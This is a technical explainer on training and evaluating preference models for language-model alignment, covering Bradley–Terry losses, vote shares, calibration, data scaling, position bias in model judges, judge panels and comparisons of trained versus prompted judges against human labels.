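When a preference model reasons before judging, its judgement depends on what it happened to write. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) shows that the probability of the human choice then becomes a ratio of averages over everything the model could have written, which differs from the average of the win probabilities from separate runs. Suppose response A gets a strength of 1 half the time and 9 the other half, while B always gets 3. The average strengths are 5 and 3, so A should win 5/8 of the time, or about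 63%. Averaging the win probabilities instead gives (1/4 + 9/12) / 2 = 50%. The paper's method estimates the correct adjustment from samples, and it outperformed earlier training methods on several benchmarks.

### Learning how strong a preference is

Raters often say how much better one response is than the other, but the basic loss doesn't use this information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common adjustments. Suppose the rater gave the strongest rating and the model's margin is 1, which makes the basic loss 0.31.

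- Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a fixed amount from the margin, such as 3 for the strongest preference. The loss rises to 2.13, which pushes the model towards a much wider margin.
- The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, giving 0.94. Strong preferences then count for more, but the target stays the same.
- Other developers treat the rating as a probability, such as 0.95. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 2.94. For the weakest preference, with a probability of 0.65, it is lowest at 0.62.

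All three require someone to pick the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the model learn thresholds along with the scores. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, for example, a margin of 1 would mean a 27% chance that the rater says "much better", 35% for "slightly better", 20% for a tie and 18% for preferring the other response. With only one threshold on each side of zero, this is Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

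On 448 test pairs with seven possible ratings, the learned thresholds predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to the other three kinds of model after training gave at best 16.1% for exact ratings and 48.7% within one level. The advantage was much smaller in picking the better response. Across three base models, two training sets and two benchmarks, the best version of the new method beat all three adjustments in 7 of 12 comparisons.

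Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average margin on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 with the basic loss to 0.50. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models' scores may be on different scales. The new method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep scores small. Training also ran for eight passes over the data, and repeated passes widen margins under the basic loss.

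In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared signals of preference strength on MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per pair. Their method ranks small groups of pairs from strongest to weakest preference and trains the model to produce margins in that order. Using agreement among the four raters as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the raters' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using the time raters took to answer did not help, possibly because they also had to answer other questions about each pair.

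Agreement was therefore the best of the three signals. Using it, the model matched the basic method's accuracy on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. This mainly helps a team that already has several labels per pair, because collecting four labels per pair instead of one costs far more than the smaller number of pairs saves.

### Majority labels or vote shares

When several people have voted on a pair, a developer can train the model on the majority label or on the share of votes. If 60% of people would choose response A, a majority of five raters will choose it 68% of the time. If 80% would choose it, the majority will do so 94% of the time. A model trained on majority labels learns to predict a panel's verdict, so its probabilities will be too extreme for predicting one person's choice. Majority labels suit a developer who wants to reproduce that verdict, while vote shares are better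 for estimating how many people would prefer each response.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows how to calculate vote shares for MultiPref. A slight preference and a clear one each count as one vote, and a tie gives half a vote to each side. Three votes for A and one tie make a share of 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. If *q* is the share for A and *m* is A's score minus B's, the loss becomes

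−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) equals *q*, which here happens at a margin of 1.95. An even split pulls the two scores together, whereas using a majority label requires choosing a winner.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for using vote shares because disagreement often reflects real differences between people, and the distribution of votes describes those differences better than any single vote can. Using vote shares doesn't require a special loss, because entering every vote as a separate example gives the same total loss, apart from a constant factor.

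Training on individual votes may work better than training on vote shares when there are few votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained models on images that people had sorted into categories. With only a few votes per image, training on each vote separately worked better than training on the share of votes each category received. With all the votes, the two methods worked equally well. Preferences between texts may behave differently, but individual votes are also the simplest option, so they are a reasonable default.

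### Whether to drop contested pairs

Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding pairs on which raters were unsure or disagreed generally made their models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but still better to include than leave out. Removing the labelers who agreed least with others also didn't help.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same data more systematically. They trained four 13-billion-parameter models on 2,000 comparisons each and tested them on 1,267 others. One training set had the highest agreement among raters, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's range of agreement, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the matched set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

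Only one model was trained on each set, so small differences among the other three could be due to chance. The selection of training pairs also seems to have changed which qualities the models' scores tracked. Gooding and Mansoor compared the most accurate version of each model with expert ratings of news summaries. The model trained on the matched range had a correlation of 0.54 for coherence and 0.35 for factual consistency, while the one trained on the pairs with the highest agreement had 0.35 for coherence and 0.75 for consistency. Raters may agree more easily on factual mistakes than on structural problems, so dropping contested pairs could remove most of the examples that teach the model about structure.

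*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its simulations, cleaner labels gave better models, and the paper suggests filtering out ambiguous pairs. But it compared clean and noisy datasets of the same size, whereas filtering leaves a team with a smaller dataset, which is the situation Stiennon and colleagues tested. The safest reading is that a team should keep the ambiguous pairs it has already paid for but not seek out more.

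In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The study then tested models only on pairs in which the rater had called one response "much better". This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, so accuracy on these pairs can't be compared with accuracy on all pairs.

### Getting more from a few thousand labels

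A large model has billions of adjustable weights and can easily memorise a few thousand pairs. Developers can avoid this by freezing the language model and training only the head, which also takes much less computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) justifies freezing by noting that the language model has already learned general features from vast amounts of text, while the head depends entirely on the preference data.

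The results depend on whether the frozen model's hidden state already contains the information the head needs. *OR Else* trained a head with about a million weights on a frozen one-billion-parameter model, using 8,000 pairs. The head reached only 60–61% accuracy, even on its training pairs.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) got much better results from a 32-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Its head has only a few thousand weights, but it beat GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, by 6.6 points on a benchmark of such judgements. The training pairs came from automatically altered captions and images and had no human labels. However, a labelled benchmark helped to choose which layer of the model to read. Altered captions mostly teach a model to notice mismatches between text and image, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

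A preference model can also be small. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained models with as few as 400 million parameters, partly by freezing layers. They rivalled models more than 175 times their size in judging reasoning and safety, but preferences in ordinary conversation remained difficult to predict.

Developers can also train the model on other people's preferences first. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this in 2021, using sources such as votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tested the idea with models of up to 72 billion parameters. The extra training improved results with human datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples, with gains of more than 5% on many important subtasks.

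WorldPM's models became better at spotting deceptive answers as the models and their pretraining data grew, and the larger ones also improved at recognising factually correct answers. Performance on subjective preferences showed no such trend. Pretraining can therefore reduce the number of labels needed to teach a model to recognise correct answers, but a team will probably still need its own labels to teach it what particular users like.

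### When training recovers the right order

Chatbot rankings and preference models use the same formula, but chatbot rankings have far more comparisons per item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that an arena with 130 chatbots and 1.7 million votes has, on average, over 26,000 votes involving each chatbot. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison. *N* responses therefore give about *N*/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each response, which takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*.

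Training can still work because the model learns a function from the hidden state to the score instead of estimating each score separately, so a comparison involving one response also helps estimate the scores of responses with similar hidden states. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true score is a sufficiently smooth function of fixed features of the text, and people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the predictions of a neural network trained with this loss will approach the true choice probabilities with more comparisons. Differences between scores can then be recovered too. The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows, and it doesn't apply if the features leave out something people care about.

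The proof also shows that close pairs are the most informative about the size of a difference. A small error in the predicted probability *p* becomes an error in the margin about 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as large, which is 4 times for an even split and about 100 times when 99% of people choose the same response. Lopsided pairs show which response is better but give little information about how much better, which is another reason to keep some close ones.

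A model needs only the right order to pick the best response. Sun and colleagues assume that raters choose the better response at least half the time, and more often as the true difference grows. They prove that a model that predicts the raters' choices well enough will order most pairs correctly, but their proof requires the model to match more than 85% of the labels. By the earlier estimate, even a perfect judge would match only about 83% of the single labels that Stiennon's team collected. The proof therefore doesn't cover data this noisy, although a model trained on such data may still get the order right.

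If only the order of the scores matters, a preference model can be trained as an ordinary classifier instead of with the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a response had won or lost, without seeing the other response, and used the output as a score. Over more than 12,000 runs, with 5,000 to 40,000 labels, the classifiers generally did better than models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. By the estimate above, about 17% of Stiennon's labels were wrong, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

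But the labels in these experiments came from other preference models, with errors added by a formula. People's mistakes are less regular, so it would be worth trying both losses on human labels before switching.

### Measuring accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. The held-out pairs should come from new prompts. Otherwise, a response that was preferred in a training pair can appear in a test pair with a different alternative, and the model can do well by memorizing it. *GFRIEND* (2025), which trained a preference model on 3,000 pairs, removed every prompt that appeared in both the training and test sets.

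Small test sets give rough estimates of accuracy. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 8,000 pairs.

A model is calibrated if responses that it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. Raw margins are often too wide. For example, if the formula predicts a 95% chance of winning at a margin of 3, but the higher-scoring response wins only 80% of those pairs, dividing every margin by 2.16 corrects the prediction without changing which response scores higher. Developers should fit this divisor, called the temperature, on different pairs from those in the final test. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted it on 11,026 pairs and tested the results on 11,535 pairs from other prompts.

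The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. The analyst groups predictions by their probability, compares the average prediction in each group with the share of actual wins, and averages the gaps. Datasets often list the chosen response first, which would make every outcome a win for the first response. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order.

A model that always predicts 50% can score perfectly on this measure, so analysts should also report the average loss or the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For a prediction of 0.73, the Brier score is 0.07 if the prediction comes true and 0.53 if it doesn't.

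Calibration can vary a lot between models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench, an older test of preference models, of 26.7% for a general 32-billion-parameter model and 5.2% for its best trained model. The pairs in RewardBench have checked answers, so a low error doesn't show that a model gives sensible probabilities when people disagree.

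### Accuracy by number of comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues trained models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 added only about 3 points. Each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8 points.

Anthropic found a similar effect of data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For judging how helpful an assistant's replies were, accuracy roughly followed

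0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds 1.0 point. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach about 66% with 5,000 comparisons and 70% with 80,000. Doubling the model's size adds only 0.5 points, much less than in the summary study. When Anthropic trained on the summary data, accuracy changed too abruptly with model size for a simple formula to fit.

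*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covered a wider range than earlier work. It trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 pairs and used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. A separate "gold" model scored the picks in place of people. The best score each model could achieve grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, though the logarithm alone fitted almost as well. Under either formula, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of pairs.

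The choice of pairs can make up for some of this. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) paired the best of several sampled responses with either a random one or the worst one. A linear head on a frozen eight-billion-parameter model did as well with 2,048 pairs drawn from 16 responses each as with 8,192 pairs drawn from two. Another preference model supplied the labels, so finding the best of 16 took very little effort. A person would need at least 15 comparisons to find it, or more than 30,000 for all 2,048 pairs. With human raters, this approach saves labels only if a less laborious method picks the candidates first.

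## Prompting a language model to choose

A team with too few human choices to train a preference model can instead prompt a language model to choose, and can change the criterion by rewriting the prompt.

### From prompt to label

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The assistant wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A second model then chose between the replies. Its prompt contained, in order:

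1. a few worked examples of the task
2. the conversation
3. a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say"
4. the two replies, marked (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:"

For each comparison, software drew one of 16 principles at random. Bai and colleagues report that this gave a more robust preference model than using the same principle every time, though they judged this by inspection.

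A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, so software can read the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) without having it write an answer. The software then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If (A) has 0.30 and (B) has 0.20, (A) gets 0.60 after rescaling.

Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these shares, used as soft labels, and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which record only the winner. This is probably because the shares were fairly well calibrated, so a reply with a 60% share was the better one about 60% of the time.

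The loss for vote shares, described earlier, is lowest at a margin of 0.41 when the soft label is 60%, and at 4.60 when it is 99%. A hard label treats both pairs as certain wins, so training keeps pushing both margins wider. The preference model then learns as much from a near toss-up as from an obvious case, even though about 40% of the near toss-ups have the wrong label.

### Reasoning before choosing

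Bai and colleagues also had the judge reason step by step before answering. On a test of 438 comparisons, this made the larger models more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so its probability was then close to 1, even on hard pairs. Assistants trained with these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more. With the tighter limit, nearly every label became either 40% or 60%, so the labels couldn't show which pairs were close, but the limit kept the target margins in training from exceeding 0.41. Averaging the probabilities from five separate pieces of reasoning is a better way to find close pairs, because their conclusions can differ. It also improved accuracy slightly on the 438 comparisons, but required five times as many calls.

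In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the value of reasoning depends on the judge. Removing reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but lowered it from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 74.2% to 68.6%. These models date from 2024, so the test is worth repeating on any current judge.

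Some providers don't expose a model's probabilities, but a team can estimate them by asking the model the same question several times and counting the answers. If ten calls split seven to three, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### The order-swap test

An order-swap test shows the judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the judge picks a different answer the second time, its choice depended at least partly on position.

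Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs for which the better answer is known. On 60 pairs, it picks the same answer in both orders and is right 54 times. On the other 40, it picks whichever answer comes first. The judge scores 54 + 40 = 94% if the dataset always lists the better answer first, but only 54% if the better answer always comes second.

There are three common ways to use the two verdicts.

- **Count a reversal as a tie.** With half credit for each tie, the judge scores 54 + 20 = 74%.
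- **Discard the reversals.** The judge is right on 54 of the remaining 60 pairs, or 90%. This suits a team that needs reliable labels and has pairs to spare, but it removes the hard cases, so the team should also report how many pairs it dropped.
- **Average the probabilities.** The chance that A is better becomes the average of A's probability when it comes first and its probability when it comes second.

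When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, averaging its probabilities across both orders can still identify the better answer. Suppose the judge gives the better answer a probability of 80% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The judge picks the first answer both times, but the better answer wins with an average of 57.5%.

Wang and colleagues found that the method of combining the two orders can make a large difference. They let Llama-3.1-8B reason and declare ties. Taking a verdict in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. The order evidently still influenced the judge's decisions, even though the prompt had told it not to let that happen.

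### How often the order matters

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each position's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger models and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 12.5 points.

Order can affect verdicts even when the average lean towards one position is small, because reversals towards the first position can cancel out reversals towards the second. In one of the political science tasks in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the average lean was 0.3 percentage points, but swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5% of comparisons. In another task, the winner changed in 8.8%, and the judge leaned towards the second position. Teams should report the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped, as well as the average lean.

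The same model can also favor different positions in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini most often chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) used the same model to compare article summaries and found signs of position bias in 329 comparisons. Of these, the model chose the second position both times in 273 and the first both times in 27. A correction measured on one task could therefore make results worse on another.

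Position matters most when the items are close. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of finance questions to decide which would take an analyst more effort to answer. Each model also rated the margin from 1 (close) to 3 (very clear). The researchers then swapped the order of the questions in 20,000 pairs. The table shows how often the winner changed.

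| Judge's margin | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 27% | 33% | 44% | 28% |
| Clear | 12% | 17% | 28% | 11% |
| Very clear | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| All pairs | 11% | 14% | 21% | 7% |

A judge choosing at random would change its answer half the time, so Flash Lite's close calls contain little information. At each margin, the combined verdict flipped about as often as Claude's, so its lower overall flip rate must come mainly from having fewer close calls.

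Zhang and colleagues weighted close calls at 0.3 in their ranking, clear ones at 1.0 and very clear ones at 1.3. With these weights and about 35 comparisons per question, using the swapped verdicts barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.996), even though many individual verdicts changed.

The judges compared the difficulty of questions, so the exact rates may not apply to comparisons of answer quality. But the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality.

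### Criteria and answer options

The criterion can be a single sentence, as in *Constitutional AI*, or a detailed rubric. A sentence is easy to change. When Bai and colleagues' assistant became too harsh, they rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies. Its behaviour seemed to improve, and they didn't need new human labels.

A rubric gives more control over the criteria judges use. Zhang and colleagues listed five aspects of difficulty, including how much information an analyst would have to find and how much reasoning the answer would need. They also warned the judges not to treat long questions as hard. But the order of a rubric's options can also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced mix of orders, and the top-ranked answer changed on 15–41% of prompts, though some of those answers may have been nearly equal in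 quality. Shuffling the options is a simple precaution.

The team must also decide whether to allow ties and degrees of preference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B was 74.2% accurate on RewardBench with two options, 73.2% with a tie added, and 70.0% with five options. This comparison favours two options, because every test pair had a winner. On the full MT-Bench data, which include pairs that people disagreed on, GPT-4o's probabilities were closest to the human vote shares when it had five options and didn't reason first. So a finer scale may be better for estimating how people would split.

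### Repeated calls and panels

Asking the same question again helps only if the answers vary. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 493 identical requests and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order of the two options, however, changed more than 8% of winners. For a judge like this, reversing the order on a second call is much more useful than repeating the same request.

A panel of different models can correct mistakes that one model makes consistently. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time. But models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

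A simple majority ignores how strong each preference is. Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the judges' margins, counting preferences for one item as positive and for the other as negative, and declared a tie if the average was within 0.5 of zero. If two judges slightly prefer A (+1 each) and one strongly prefers B (−3), the average is −0.33, which is a tie, whereas a simple majority would choose A.

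Panel members can also judge by different criteria. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each scoring answers on one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in preference scores, a simple average explained 50%, and a trained combination explained 58%. But the preference scores came from a language model playing 14 different people, so the results may not hold for human raters.

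### Estimating reliability without human labels

A trained combination needs labels to learn from. Other methods estimate each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. Suppose three judges have independent errors, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is better. If *r*₁ is the first judge's accuracy and *a*₁₂ is how often judges 1 and 2 agree, then

(2r₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

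If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

Like the earlier equation for human labelers, this one has a second solution, in which the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model of 1979 generalizes this idea by estimating how often each judge gives each answer for each true label. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to model judges and chooses between such solutions by assuming that the majority is usually right.

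Shared errors can badly distort the estimates. Suppose judges 2 and 3 are still 80% and 70% accurate, but make many of the same mistakes and agree on 80% of pairs. The formula then gives them accuracies of 97% and 82%, and the best judge's estimate falls from 90% to 75%, so a vote weighted by these estimates would give the best judge the least weight.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add reliability to the Bradley–Terry model:

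P(judge k prefers A) = σ(γₖ × (score of A − score of B))

Here γₖ (gamma) measures how strongly judge *k* responds to differences in score. If A scores one point more than B, a judge with a gamma of 3 chooses A 95% of the time, and a judge with a gamma of 0.05 does so 51% of the time. Fitting the gammas along with the scores gives judges who agree with the shared ranking larger gammas and more influence over it.

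On Chatbot Arena data, this raised the rank correlation with human voters from 0.970 to 0.996 for 20 chatbots. In simulations with judges of unequal quality, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals missed the true scores more often as the amount of data grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

A high gamma doesn't prove that a judge is correct. *Who can we trust?* uses a similar model with eight small judges. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.90 with how rarely each judge produced cycles, but at only 0.72 with how well each judge's ranking matched human scores. For article summaries, weighting the judges by these estimates raised the average correlation with human scores only from 0.494 to 0.505. The paper also notes that without true labels, no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

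Xu and colleagues also assume that each judge is equally reliable on every kind of task. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. Three judges compare correct but terse code with polished code that has a fatal bug. A coding expert has a 62% chance of preferring the correct code, while two generalists each have a 15% chance. The average is 31%, so the buggy code wins, and collecting more votes only makes that result look more certain.

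Their model keeps a shared ranking but adds terms for the kinds of answers that particular judges favour. It predicted judges' choices in new comparisons more accurately, improving from 58% to 65% on Chatbot Arena. In the coding example, it would show that the expert disagrees with the generalists, but its shared ranking would still put the buggy code first, so someone has to know which judge is the expert.

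Large amounts of biased data can also distort the model's ranking. Yu and colleagues added a source that always favoured certain AI systems and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.62 on the best of four datasets and −0.33 on the worst.

### Calls per pair

| Design | Calls per pair |
|---|---|
| One judge, one order | 1 |
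| One judge, both orders | 2 |
| One judge, second order only for close calls | 1 + share of close calls |
| One judge, five samples in each order | 10 |
| Three judges, both orders | 6 |
| Nine judges, both orders | 18 |

Rubrics and worked examples make the prompt longer, and reasoning makes the output longer, but none of them adds model calls. Estimating reliability requires a panel, but no calls beyond those used for the panel's judgments.

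The easiest way to protect against position bias is to randomize the order of each pair, as the sample code in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) does. Individual verdicts can still depend on position, but across many pairs neither system gains an advantage from it.

When comparing two systems, judging each pair once in random order can be more efficient than judging it in both orders. Suppose a team can make 2,000 model calls, the systems are about equally good, and 40% of verdicts flip when the order changes. Judging 2,000 pairs once each in random order gives a win rate with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for judging 1,000 pairs in both orders. Random order remains more efficient as long as fewer than half the verdicts flip and the team has enough pairs to use a different one for each call.

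Judging each pair in both orders is worth the extra calls when pairs are scarce or each verdict matters, such as when a verdict will become a training label. A team can also swap only a sample to measure the flip rate. Zhang and colleagues swapped 20,000 of roughly 77,000 pairs, so their three judges needed just under four calls per pair instead of the six needed to swap every pair.

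## Comparing trained models, prompted models and majority votes on the same pairs

Prompting a judge takes much less work than training a preference model, so a team needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by prompting instead. Scores from separate studies can't reliably show this, because some sets of pairs are much easier to judge than others. The most useful studies test both kinds of judge on the same pairs, against the same human labels.

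### Early results on general assistants

Bai and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in 2022, using the 438 test questions mentioned earlier. Each question paired a better reply with a worse one. Anthropic's researchers had written 221 of the questions for an earlier project, but models were already answering well over 90% of them correctly. The researchers therefore added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, a helpful and harmless reply counted as better than an evasive one.

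The preference models had learned from several hundred thousand human labels, while the prompted models answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question. When they reasoned step by step, the largest prompted models, with 52 billion parameters, did almost as well as the preference models, and the trend suggested that still larger ones would match them. The test suited prompting because the researchers wrote the pairs to illustrate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which a prompt can name. It may also have disadvantaged the preference models, because the hired raters they learned from had often rewarded evasive replies.

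*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. The human judges, mostly graduate students, judged answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions. These are the agreement rates for the first part of each question.

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
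| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a reversed verdict counted as a tie. The widely quoted 85% leaves out ties, so it excludes the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself and covers the easier comparisons.

GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because its choices vary less than theirs. By the calculation used earlier for OpenAI's labelers, 81% agreement between people implies that each person is right 89% of the time. GPT-4 would then be right about 94% of the time, more often than one person but less often than a majority of three, which would be right 97% of the time. This estimate assumes that GPT-4 shared no biases with the students.

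A small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found the same pattern on harder material. Five experts compared each of 10 pairs of research reports written by AI. Any two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time on average, while the model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. By the same calculation, each expert is right 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time. The judge could therefore be nearly perfect, but the uncertainty interval around its 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and coin tosses would match at least 8 of 10 majorities about 5% of the time.

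### Preferences that general models miss

Prompted models do worse when people's preferences follow a pattern that the prompt doesn't describe. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. For each of 258 conversations, they placed an ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, adjusting the wording to fit. They compared all six pairings of the four versions, with and without a "Sponsored" label on the ad.

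University students and researchers answered six questions about each pair, such as which version they preferred overall and which ad they would be more likely to click. They could choose either version or a tie. This produced 18,576 judgements, exactly one per question for each pair. With only one answer to each question, there is no majority label and no way to calculate a held-out rater baseline, so it is unclear whether an accuracy of 50% is poor or close to the best possible.

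Eight leading models answered the same questions from a prompt. Ai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the choices from 80% of the conversations, or about 7,400 human judgements for each labelling condition. They tested all the models on the remaining conversations.

| Judge | Ad labelled | Ad not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Eight prompted models (range) | 44.0–48.1% | 46.2–50.3% |
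| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The trained model beat every prompted one, but its lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from ties. Ai and colleagues report each model's accuracy separately for each answer that people gave, and these figures imply that people chose a tie about 20% of the time with the label and 17% without it. On unlabelled ads, GPT-5.4 identified 3% of the ties and the trained model identified 53%. That difference adds 8.4 points to the trained model's overall accuracy, which is more than its whole 5.4-point lead over GPT-5.4.

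On unlabelled pairs that had a winner, GPT-5.4 picked the winner 60% of the time and the trained model did so 56% of the time. Some of the trained model's errors were probably pairs it called ties when the person had a preference, so it might do as well as GPT-5.4 if forced to choose. Still, a team that only needs winners would gain less from training than the table suggests. Training looks more useful if the alternative is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did worse than the trained model on both ties and winners when the ad had no label.

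The lead on labelled ads is less certain. The test set has 3,714 rows, but a fifth of the conversations can supply only about 1,870 human judgements, so each judgement seems to appear twice, once in each order. The reported margins of error, about 1.6 points, are what 3,714 separate judgements would give. Counting each judgement once would widen them to about 2.3 points, and judgements about the same conversation are not fully independent. The 2.4-point lead over the best prompted model could therefore be due to chance. The 5.4-point lead on unlabelled ads is harder to attribute to chance.

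### Why a majority of models didn't help

The eight models agreed with each other 65% of the time on labelled ads and 63% on unlabelled ones. Each agreed with people less often than that. They probably shared many errors, which a majority vote can't remove.

To see what the models had in common, Ai and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model with ties to calculate how strongly each judge favoured each position. Each judge's four scores add up to 1, so a judge with no preference would score 0.25 for each position. These are the scores for overall preference.

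| Judge | Before | Early | Late | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, no label | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no label | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| People, with label | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4, with label | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with label | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

People preferred an ad late in the answer when it was unlabelled and after the answer when it was labelled. Seven of the eight models preferred it after the answer in both cases. The eighth, Mistral Large 3, changed its preference in the same way people did.

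The models' scores are also more extreme, but this is not necessarily a mistake, because people's tastes differ, which makes their combined scores less extreme, while a single model can apply the same taste every time. Ranking the options in the wrong order is more serious. When the ad had no label, people chose "late" over "after" 56% of the time, excluding ties, while GPT-5.4 did so 30% of the time, so a developer who relied on GPT-5.4 would choose the position people liked less.

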